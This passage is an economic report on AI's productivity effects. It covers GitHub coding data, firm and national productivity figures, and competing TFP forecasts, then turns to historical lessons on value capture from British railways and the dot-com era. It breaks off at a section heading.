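A merged pull request is still several steps from a product that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains after each step, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many programmers from the same year may have been using AI privately.

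The study covers three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which spread from 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in 2025, edit many files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, along with a simple model's prediction for autocomplete if the tool helps only with writing lines of code.

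| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +30% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +9% | 1.3 times |

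With all three generations, programmers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with other work, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues found that the autocomplete results fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the other work. With their numbers, the formula for each step is:

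gain at the next stage = (0.75 × gain⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A 228% gain multiplies lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to that figure gives 1.54 for files, then 1.30 for commits and, after three more steps, 1.09 for releases. The gain shrinks at each step because people do the same amount of other work as before. Even if lines of code rose without limit, the modeled gain in releases would still be about 9%.

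This limit holds only if people don't change what they do. A programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time testing it, which would raise the number of releases further. Agents also help with later stages. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65%, far more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code alone. If future tools can review and test reliably, more of the gain should reach the final product.

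Agents often write longer code for the same purpose, so 17 times as many lines does not mean 17 times as much useful work, and some of the shrinkage in the table may not be lost productivity. Commits are a better starting point, but the drop from commits to releases is still large.

The 30% figure for releases is rough because it adds an effect measured on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to one measured on different people in 2025. It also covers only programmers who had recently released something. Among users of interactive agents, releases rose by 29% for those who adopted Claude Code and barely changed for those who adopted GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex. Part of the measured effect at every stage could come from people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that commits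 rose by 23% after adoption, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether customers used more software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. Yet the total downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

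The extra apps may be worse, or they may be good apps that nobody has found, since the time people spend on their phones and the space in search results did not double. The data can't separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves. If a hospital used AI to build its own scheduling system, for example, the system would not be counted even if it saved staff a lot of time.

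### Beginners or experts?

The support study suggests that AI mainly helps beginners, but the results for programmers are mixed. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% for the most active. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers, in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

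This is partly because the gains are expressed as percentages. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three gains 200%, while someone who goes from 20 to 32 gains 60% but adds six times as many commits. Activity is also a poor measure of skill, since an expert may contribute to public projects only occasionally.

An inexperienced support agent can often use an AI's suggested reply unchanged, whereas a programmer has to judge whether suggested code will work with the rest of the program. Gains among experts would probably matter more to a firm than gains among novices, because experts tend to produce more and to check other people's work.

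### From a worker's hours to a firm's output

A large gain on one task can become a small gain for a firm even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a firm's staff work 4,000 hours a week in total and AI saves them 160. Colleagues spend 40 more hours checking the results, which leaves 120. Staff use 40 of those hours to work at a gentler pace or polish things that were already good enough, and spend the other 80 on extra work. If that work is as valuable as the rest, output rises by 2%.

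Evidence on whole jobs points to effects of this size or smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied time saved, earnings and hours in Denmark. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects there were smaller than 1%. They also find that traditional companies often reorganise little, even when individual workers become more productive.

Earnings are an imperfect guide to output. If AI helps an employee do 5% more work, her pay may stay the same because her employer keeps the whole gain or passes it on to customers through lower prices. Recorded hours are imperfect too, because someone who finishes early may still be paid for the full day. The Danish results are strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but only weak evidence against a modest effect on output.

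The Danish results also come from before coding agents were widespread, and they cover many kinds of work. Most of the recent evidence of large gains comes from software, where output is easier to test, so the doubling at He and colleagues' company is not a reliable estimate for the average office.

### Which explanations the data can separate

Review time is the best-documented reason for the gap between gains in tasks and gains in firms. A study by He and colleagues measured this delay directly and found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. Demirer and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, but they inferred the bottleneck from shrinking gains and did not measure how long people spent on each stage. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests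 making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages of development. If bottlenecks are the main problem, firms that make these changes should release more software than firms that only buy the tools.

Task selection can also bias results, in either direction. Laboratory tasks that suit AI make the gains look too large, as do records of tasks that people chose to give it. In METR's second trial, the gain looked too small because participants held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. Nobody knows the size of this bias, since those tasks were never timed.

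Researchers have much less evidence on what people do with the time they save. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied worked about one extra day a month, so they did not take the saved time off. But the company had set a public target, and staff without one may behave differently. Data on earnings and hours can't distinguish workers who save no time from those who save time and do nothing productive with it. Researchers would need to measure both time saved and work produced for the same people.

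Early studies tested older models, which explains part of the difference between their results and those of recent studies. Unfamiliarity with AI may explain another part. The two are hard to separate because programmers gained experience while the models were improving. Demirer and colleagues followed a group who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. The group's gains stabilised for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, so Demirer and colleagues credit better models more than practice. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users did not gain more than non-users after any model release.

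The two findings conflict less than they appear to. By the last release, only 36 developers at the company were working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Non-users could also benefit from a better model through automated reviews. Heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause of it.

If productivity gains come mostly from practice, today's beginners will become more productive even if models stop improving, which would fit the delayed gains of the productivity J-curve. Gains that come mostly from better models depend on further progress but could reach new users quickly. A company could test which matters more by giving a new model to a random half of its staff a few months before the rest.

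## National productivity so far and the forecasts

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In March, the bureau put average growth at 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Productivity therefore grew no faster in the past year than the cycle average, even though far more firms were using AI.

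Quarterly growth varies widely around the yearly figure. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The 3.6% figure will probably be revised up, because it relies on a first estimate of 3.4% GDP growth (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026), which the Commerce Department has since raised to 4.3%. But one strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting increase. Output per hour also grew at a rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and two quarters later it had almost stopped growing.

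### Why output per hour can rise while TFP falls

Total factor productivity (TFP) should be a better guide to whether firms are finding better ways to work, but it also rises when firms work their staff and equipment harder. If a restaurant serves 100 meals on a quiet evening and 120 on a busy one, with the same cooks, hours and ovens, its measured TFP is 20% higher on the busy evening, even though its methods haven't changed.

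Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate how hard firms are using labour and capital, and subtract the effect from productivity growth. The table shows the latest annual growth rates, in percent, from the bank's *Total Factor Productivity* series.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
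| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Harder use of labour and capital | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Over these four quarters, output per hour grew 2.0%. More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce contributed about 0.9 percentage points, and more intensive use of capital and workers contributed 1.5 points. Adjusted TFP, which would reflect better ways of working, fell by 0.4%.

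The fall in the adjusted figures probably does not mean that American firms got worse at their work. The adjustment for how hard people and machines are working is uncertain, because nobody can observe this directly, and a single year of adjusted figures is a weak guide. The productivity J-curve could also explain some of the fall, if firms had staff redesigning their processes. But the adjusted figures do not support the idea that AI is already making the whole economy more efficient.

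Much of the extra capital is AI equipment. Wiseman reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6%. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May, similarly concluded from data since 2022 that workers had become more productive because they had better tools, but that the broader gains TFP is meant to measure had not appeared.

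### How much of the pickup could be due to AI

Over a longer period, American productivity growth has clearly improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% in the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the faster growth, which began within months of ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, fewer than 4% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it leaves out the strong third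 quarter. They also think productivity growth may rise further over the next several years, as companies finish data centres and people learn to use AI better.

Some of the pickup may come from undercounted hours. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but did not change its estimate of output, which raised measured productivity. The Bureau corrects its monthly employment figures against the reports that firms file for state unemployment insurance. These reports require names and Social Security numbers, and the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many firms leave unauthorised immigrants out of them, though the same firms may include these workers in the headcount they give the Bureau. If the missing people are still working, the productivity figures include their output but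 not their hours after the correction. A constant undercount would not affect growth, but one that grew by 0.2% of all hours each year would add 0.2 percentage points to measured productivity growth.

The best case that AI's effect on productivity is already visible comes from industry data, because AI should help most where people use it most. National accounts have no entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a study using the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's data, estimates its effect indirectly. The study finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs. This result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive, which is a serious weakness because economists are arguing about the timing. The main model also links AI to a shift towards younger workers. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence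 that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers, and if that effect is fewer jobs, the two findings are hard to reconcile.

Executives surveyed by the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks said AI had made their firms more productive and that they expected further gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, measured smaller gains than the executives perceived. In March, Goldman Sachs found a productivity boost of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*.

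Humlum and Vestergaard found effects below 1% in Denmark, which is consistent with what Carollo and colleagues see in the United States. But even a 1% gain, built up over two years, would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

San Francisco Fed researchers think an AI boom could already have begun without showing clearly in the data. If today resembles the mid-1990s, they note, a boom "will only become clear in retrospect" (reported in Bove, 2026). They may be right, but the data would look much the same today if no boom were coming.

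### The rule behind most forecasts

Many forecasts of AI's effect use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in an economy that uses its resources efficiently, Hulten's theorem gives this rule:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose firms use AI for tasks that make up 5% of GDP, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 15%. The economy can do the same work with 0.75% fewer resources (5% × 15%) and use the savings to produce something else. If that takes a decade, AI adds less than 0.08 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. If the tasks make up 20% of GDP and the saving is 30%, the gain is 6%, or about 0.6 points a year over a decade.

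The second forecast is eight times the first, although neither set of inputs is absurd. Economists who agree on the theory can therefore still disagree about whether AI will add little to growth or be one of its main causes.

### Why two forecasts differ by a factor of ten

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecast that AI would raise American TFP by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Both forecasts estimate the share of GDP in affected tasks by multiplying the share that AI could affect by the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable. They also multiply by labour's share of the value produced, because they count only savings on labour.

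| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's forecast with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The last column shows Acemoglu's forecast with one of his inputs replaced by Aghion and Bunel's. Exposure makes the most difference, followed by the share of tasks worth doing with AI. The saving per task, which most experiments measure, matters less, and labour's share hardly matters. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for all four inputs and the formula multiplies them, so the gap between the forecasts is large and no single input accounts for it.

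### Which inputs the evidence from 2026 has changed

Korinek and colleagues estimated similar inputs for mid-2026 as the starting point for their forecasts. They measured exposure from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Tasks with substantial work-related use made up 14% of all work, with tasks where Claude only assisted counted as half and tasks with little use as zero. Acemoglu's 20% was meant to cover everything AI could affect over a decade. If people already use one company's model in 14% of work by a cautious count, 20% now looks too low. The two measures differ slightly, because Acemoglu's is a share of GDP and Korinek and colleagues' is a share of pay.

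It is harder to say whether 60% is right. That figure is close to the 62% of American workers who have what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). AI would reach 60% only if it could help with nearly everything those people do.

The evidence on adoption has moved in the same direction, but less decisively. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI in about 10% of the cases where it could help. This is well below the share of firms that use AI, because most of those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Acemoglu's figure of 23% is for a decade, so 10% after two years doesn't contradict it. But the share of firms using AI has risen by nearly half in the past year, and if use grew at anything like that pace, it would reach 23% long before 2034.

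The assumed average saving per task has changed least. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI currently cuts the cost of a task by 26% to 36%, almost entirely between Acemoglu's 27% and Aghion and Bunel's 40%. Estimates based on conversations with Claude imply that people work about five times as fast with AI, but Korinek and colleagues count only about a quarter of that gain (in logarithms) to match the results of field trials. This caution seems right, because programmers now write far more code with AI but their software releases have grown much less, and there is little evidence outside software that the typical saving has risen.

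Multiplying these inputs by labour's 60% share of income gives a rough estimate of what AI has done so far:

0.6 × 14% × 10% × (0.30 to 0.45) ≈ 0.25% to 0.4%

The last term expresses the saving in logarithms, which Korinek and colleagues use because they suit large changes better. A gain of this size since 2024 would not be visible in figures that swing by several percentage points between quarters, so it fits the small effect that Carollo and colleagues describe. It would also be about half the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. The estimate relies on assumed inputs, and the measured gain could be smaller, but it suggests that Acemoglu's forecast will prove too low unless progress almost stops.

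### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out almost all the value of new services, such as a tutor for every child. This omission could be large. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said their gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

The rule also ignores faster research, one of the reasons Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity. Korinek and colleagues add research to their model but find that it makes little difference by 2030. They assume that research spending is a fixed share of output, so if AI makes the economy 5% larger, research spending also rises by 5%. That raises TFP growth only from 1.00% a year to about 1.05%, and the extra discoveries take decades to accumulate. Even in the most dramatic of their three scenarios, the extra research adds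 only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030.

That estimate is probably too low, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, because their model leaves out the feedback from better research to better AI. If AI systems start to improve their successors, that feedback could accelerate growth more than any other channel.

The theorem is exact only for tiny improvements, because it treats each task's share of GDP as fixed. Under Baumol's cost disease, that share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so further savings raise productivity less. This correction is still modest by 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4% in the most dramatic scenario, while the full model gives 13.4%. The error from simple multiplication would be far larger if AI did most of the economy's work.

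Finally, the rule forecasts TFP, and GDP can rise much more than TFP. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 a day for a task and then switches to an AI system that costs $90 a day to run. The $10 the firm saves is the TFP gain. But if the worker finds another job where she produces $100 a day, GDP rises by $100, of which $90 pays for the extra computers and their upkeep. If she doesn't find one, GDP doesn't rise. Comparing one economist's TFP forecast with another's GDP forecast can therefore make their disagreement look several times larger than it is.

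### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026), and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies his co-author Peter McCrory as an Anthropic economist. Another co-author, Charles Jones, had worked with Aghion on the bottleneck model. Anthropic has a financial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, but the paper lists every assumption and attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and in the mildest one AI does very little.

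| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
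| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario assumes slow adoption, with people using AI for only a fifth of what it could do, and no improvement in the saving on each task. Its TFP gain is about the same as Acemoglu's but arrives in six years instead of ten.

In the substantial scenario, the most important assumption is that AI does 12% of all work by 2030, most of it without a person. This draws in enough investment to make the stock of machines, software and buildings 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI, which is why GDP rises by 8.3% when TFP rises by only 3.1%. Aghion and Bunel forecast a slightly larger TFP gain, at 0.68 percentage points a year compared with the scenario's average of 0.51.

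The extreme scenario requires AI to become able to do far more, firms to adopt it much faster, and the saving per task to rise sharply, all within a short time. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Growth would be well above 10% a year, a rate that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

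The scenarios differ more in the share of work done with AI than in the saving per task. The share is 7.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the saving (measured in logarithms) is 2.7 times as high. Multiplying these two ratios gives the twentyfold difference in TFP.

Economists including Acemoglu and Moll reviewed a draft for Anthropic. They did not have to endorse its conclusions, and the company published a summary of the criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment than a scenario. Others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could make the results too low, and recessions and financial crises, which could make them too high.

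Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, but about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. The answers show how divided people are, but they are weak evidence about what will happen.

### Data that could separate the forecasts by 2028

The scenarios are nearly identical until mid-2026, so we can't tell from the productivity figures published so far which is more likely. After that they diverge, slowly at first. The values below are rough estimates for mid-2028, based on the paper's adoption curves and approximate formulas. By the same measure, AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

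| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| AI's contribution to TFP growth, mid-2026 to mid-2028 | 0.1 points a year | 0.5 points a year | 2.1 points a year |
| Total growth in output per worker, same period | 1.9% a year | 3.0% a year | 7% a year |

Output per worker could settle whether the extreme scenario is under way. American productivity has not grown by close to 7% a year for two consecutive years in modern times, and no plausible error in counting hours could hide such growth or make it appear when it hadn't happened.

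Growth of 3% a year would be much weaker evidence for the substantial scenario, because it could also come from an investment boom or from firms working their staff harder, as it partly has since 2023. Adjusted TFP would help to distinguish these causes, because it should grow half a point a year faster if AI is making work more efficient, but no faster if firms are only buying more equipment. But adjusted TFP has swung by more than four points within a year, so economists would need several years of data to detect a half-point difference with any confidence.

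Researchers should be able to check the forecasts' inputs before they can check the totals. Surveys that ask workers how many hours they spend using AI, and for which tasks, could show by 2028 whether AI's share of work has roughly doubled, as in the modest scenario, or nearly quadrupled. Field trials could show whether the saving per task has grown, if they count the time colleagues spend checking the results. If AI's share of work quadrupled but productivity growth did not change, the savings would probably have been smaller than assumed or absorbed by bottlenecks. If productivity growth rose to 3% but AI's share of work barely changed, something other than AI would probably be responsible.

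Industry data would also help test whether AI is behind faster productivity growth. If it is, productivity should accelerate most in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, and in the years after they adopted it. An equally strong acceleration in industries that use little AI would suggest a wider cause.

This evidence can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from the modest scenario. The two differ by about 0.05 percentage points of TFP growth a year, while the March revision changed the average growth of output per hour over the business cycle by 0.2 points. Readers can judge which forecast is closer to the truth only by examining the inputs, though the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

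According to Marketplace (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on productivity growth this decade, with Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, taking the optimistic side. The bet is about total growth, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed nothing. Growth had already sped up before AI was in wide use, and those years count towards the result.

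## Who captures the value of a new technology

Even if AI raises productivity as much as optimists forecast, competition may pass most of the gain on to customers. Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that its makers keep as profit, and it can be small even for a very useful technology.

Investors' returns also depend on what they paid for their shares. A company that keeps 1% of the benefit from an invention can reward its shareholders well if the invention was cheap and they bought early, while a company that keeps half can still disappoint shareholders who bought expecting more.

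### The 2% estimate

In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If firms keep part of what an innovation saves, their profits should rise when productivity grows quickly, and the size of that rise indicates how much they keep.

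He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and that competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. Suppose an invention saves society $100 million every year. Its maker earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the tenth. At an assumed discount rate of 9%, the maker's profits are worth about $26 million today and the savings about $1.2 billion, so the maker keeps 2.2% of the benefit.

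We can't infer much about a single dominant firm from this average. If 100 inventions are worth $1 billion each, innovators keep 2% on average if each keeps 2%, but also if four keep half and the other 96 keep nothing. Productivity growth also includes gains that nobody could have owned, such as good management ideas that spread from firm to firm. Nordhaus's figure is a reason to doubt that AI companies as a group will keep most of the value of AI, but a single company might still keep most of the value it creates.

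### British railways in the 1840s

British investors put £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP, into railways in 1847, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Between 1845 and 1850 they spent £158 million, nearly all of it private money. An index of railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that originally cost £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

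The railways earned £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, which would have been more than a tenth of GDP. In 1852 the railways earned £15 million.

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the East Anglian Railway as one of the more extreme examples:

| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
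| Construction cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) |
| Yearly profit as a share of construction cost | 7.7% | about 2.4% |

The last figure assumes that running costs took the same share of revenue as in the plan. Across the country, new lines typically cost 50% to 100% more than their promoters had promised. There was also fraud, but Odlyzko argues that it only hid the poor returns for a while.

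Railways also took business from one another. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, used timetables to work out which stretches of line passengers could avoid by taking another route. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches still had none. Many other new lines served thinly populated districts. Campbell and Turner don't think the managers were incompetent, because each company had good reason to expand once its rivals were expanding, even though shareholders might have done best if no railway had.

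The country kept the railway network, which tripled from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 7,300 in 1852. Travellers and businesses gained most from it. Coal carried by road had doubled in price within a dozen miles of the mine, and railways made it much cheaper to move. Landowners also gained by selling land to the railway companies, and lawyers collected fees for steering the plans through Parliament. In 1855 The Economist called railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

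*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway boom in the 1830s that made money for its investors despite being wildly speculative. Their success helped persuade people to invest in railways in the 1840s. These later investors correctly expected railways to become enormous but misjudged how soon it would happen. By 1905, railways in Britain and Ireland earned £109 million a year.

### Internet and telecommunications companies around 2000

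The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It took until 2015 to regain its peak.

Odlyzko says that, apart from the fall in share prices, the two biggest investment disasters of the period were long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States and 3G mobile phone licences in Europe. Each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros. The licence money went to European governments, so taxpayers gained what the phone companies' shareholders lost.

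Much of the fibre that investors paid for carried no traffic at first, and several of its owners went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002. The cables remained in the ground, and other companies bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. The cheap capacity later helped businesses such as video streaming, and most of the benefit went to people who had never owned telecommunications shares.

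Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% but regained their peak in about 2009, and shareholders who held on eventually made many times their money. Google did even better, but it was still private during the crash, so an investor who correctly predicted in 2000 that the internet would transform the economy could not have bought its shares on the stock market. Odlyzko recounts that Yahoo thought search so unimportant that it paid other firms, eventually including Google, to provide it.

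Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, also survived. Its yearly revenue tripled over the next 25 years, but its shares did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

### Could prices crash without anyone making a mistake?

A bubble is a price above what expected future cash flows can justify at a plausible discount rate. A boom followed by a crash doesn't prove there was a bubble. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) built a model in which shares in a new technology rise and then fall even though investors are rational throughout.

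At first only a few small firms use the technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it fails, their shares collapse, but an investor who owns many other assets loses little of her wealth. She will therefore accept a modest expected return, which supports a high share price.

Good results from a new technology raise expected profits, and share prices climb. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, any disappointment would hurt most companies at the same time, and owning many different shares would no longer protect an investor. She wants a higher return for taking that risk, so she will pay less for the same expected profits.

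In this simplified example, the share price is the expected yearly profit divided by the return investors require:

| Stage | Expected yearly profit per share | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms try the technology | $6 | 5% | $120 |
| Early results are good | $10 | 5% | $200 |
| Wide adoption is almost certain | $12 | 8% | $150 |

In the last step the price falls by a quarter, even though expected profit rises by a fifth. Investors don't see the fall coming because they can't tell in advance which technologies will spread. The pattern looks regular in hindsight partly because researchers study the technologies that did spread.

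Pástor and Veronesi found that the internet boom showed several of the signs their model predicts. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq became three times as volatile, and its tendency to move with the whole market doubled.

However, Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the crash depends on the artificial assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, so the risk jumps. If firms can choose when to adopt, the risk builds gradually and prices keep rising, except under assumptions that Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible.

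The theory also requires profits to improve while prices fall, but Gutierrez and Ready show that internet companies' profitability dropped sharply as their shares collapsed. The British railways of the 1840s also earned far less than investors had expected. In both crashes, disappointing profits explain the fall better than rising risk. If AI shares crash, disappointing profits would be the first explanation to check.

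### What a sharp rise in prices predicts

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

The risk of a crash increased with the size of the rise. It was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. Yet average returns after these sharp rises were about the same as the market's.

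Both findings can be true because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If five industries fall by 40% and five rise by 60%, the average return is 10%, even though half crashed. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Even the industries that did crash gained another 30% on average over about six months before crashing, so anyone who bet against them too early could lose a lot of money.

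A boom was more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile or were rising faster and faster, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when younger companies were outperforming older ones. In the American data, fast sales growth did not help predict which industries would crash. All these results rest on few independent events, since four of the 40 cases belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s.

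### What lets makers keep the value

A company can keep prices above its costs only if something stops competitors from undercutting it. Four things commonly do:

- **Scarce inputs:** the company controls something that others need and can't quickly produce, as landowners along a railway route did.
- **Switching costs:** customers would have to spend money or time to change supplier.
- **Scale:** a large company can spread fixed costs, such as research, over more sales than a small one can.
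- **A lasting lead:** the product stays better than its rivals for long enough to earn back what it cost to develop.

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) recommend judging each layer of the AI industry separately because these protections differ so much between layers.

Chip designers are the best protected. Nvidia has all four advantages, since advanced manufacturing capacity is limited, many programmers have built their work on its software, and its huge sales pay for research that keeps it ahead. But Google and Amazon, two of the biggest buyers of computing equipment, also design their own chips. Scarcity would also end if customers stopped building data centres, as Cisco found when telecommunications companies stopped expanding.

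Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can capture value because sites with enough electricity are scarce and customers can't easily move years of data to another company's systems. Their main danger is that, like the railways, they will together build too much because each expands when its rivals do. AI servers are also a worse asset to be left with than track or fibre, because they become outdated in years rather than decades.

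Model developers have economies of scale, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. But several developers are large enough to benefit from this, so scale mainly protects them from small newcomers. Their scarcest input is computing power, which many of them buy from the first two layers.

Most companies that sell applications built on other firms' models have the weakest position. Wang and Chen warn that these products could become interchangeable, and AI makes competing software cheaper to write. The company that doubled its pull requests, for example, mostly moved from Cursor to Claude Code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, is one of several developers whose models Cursor can run, so Cursor lost much of this work to one of its own suppliers. Applications are safer if they depend on data that competitors can't get.

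### How easily customers can change models

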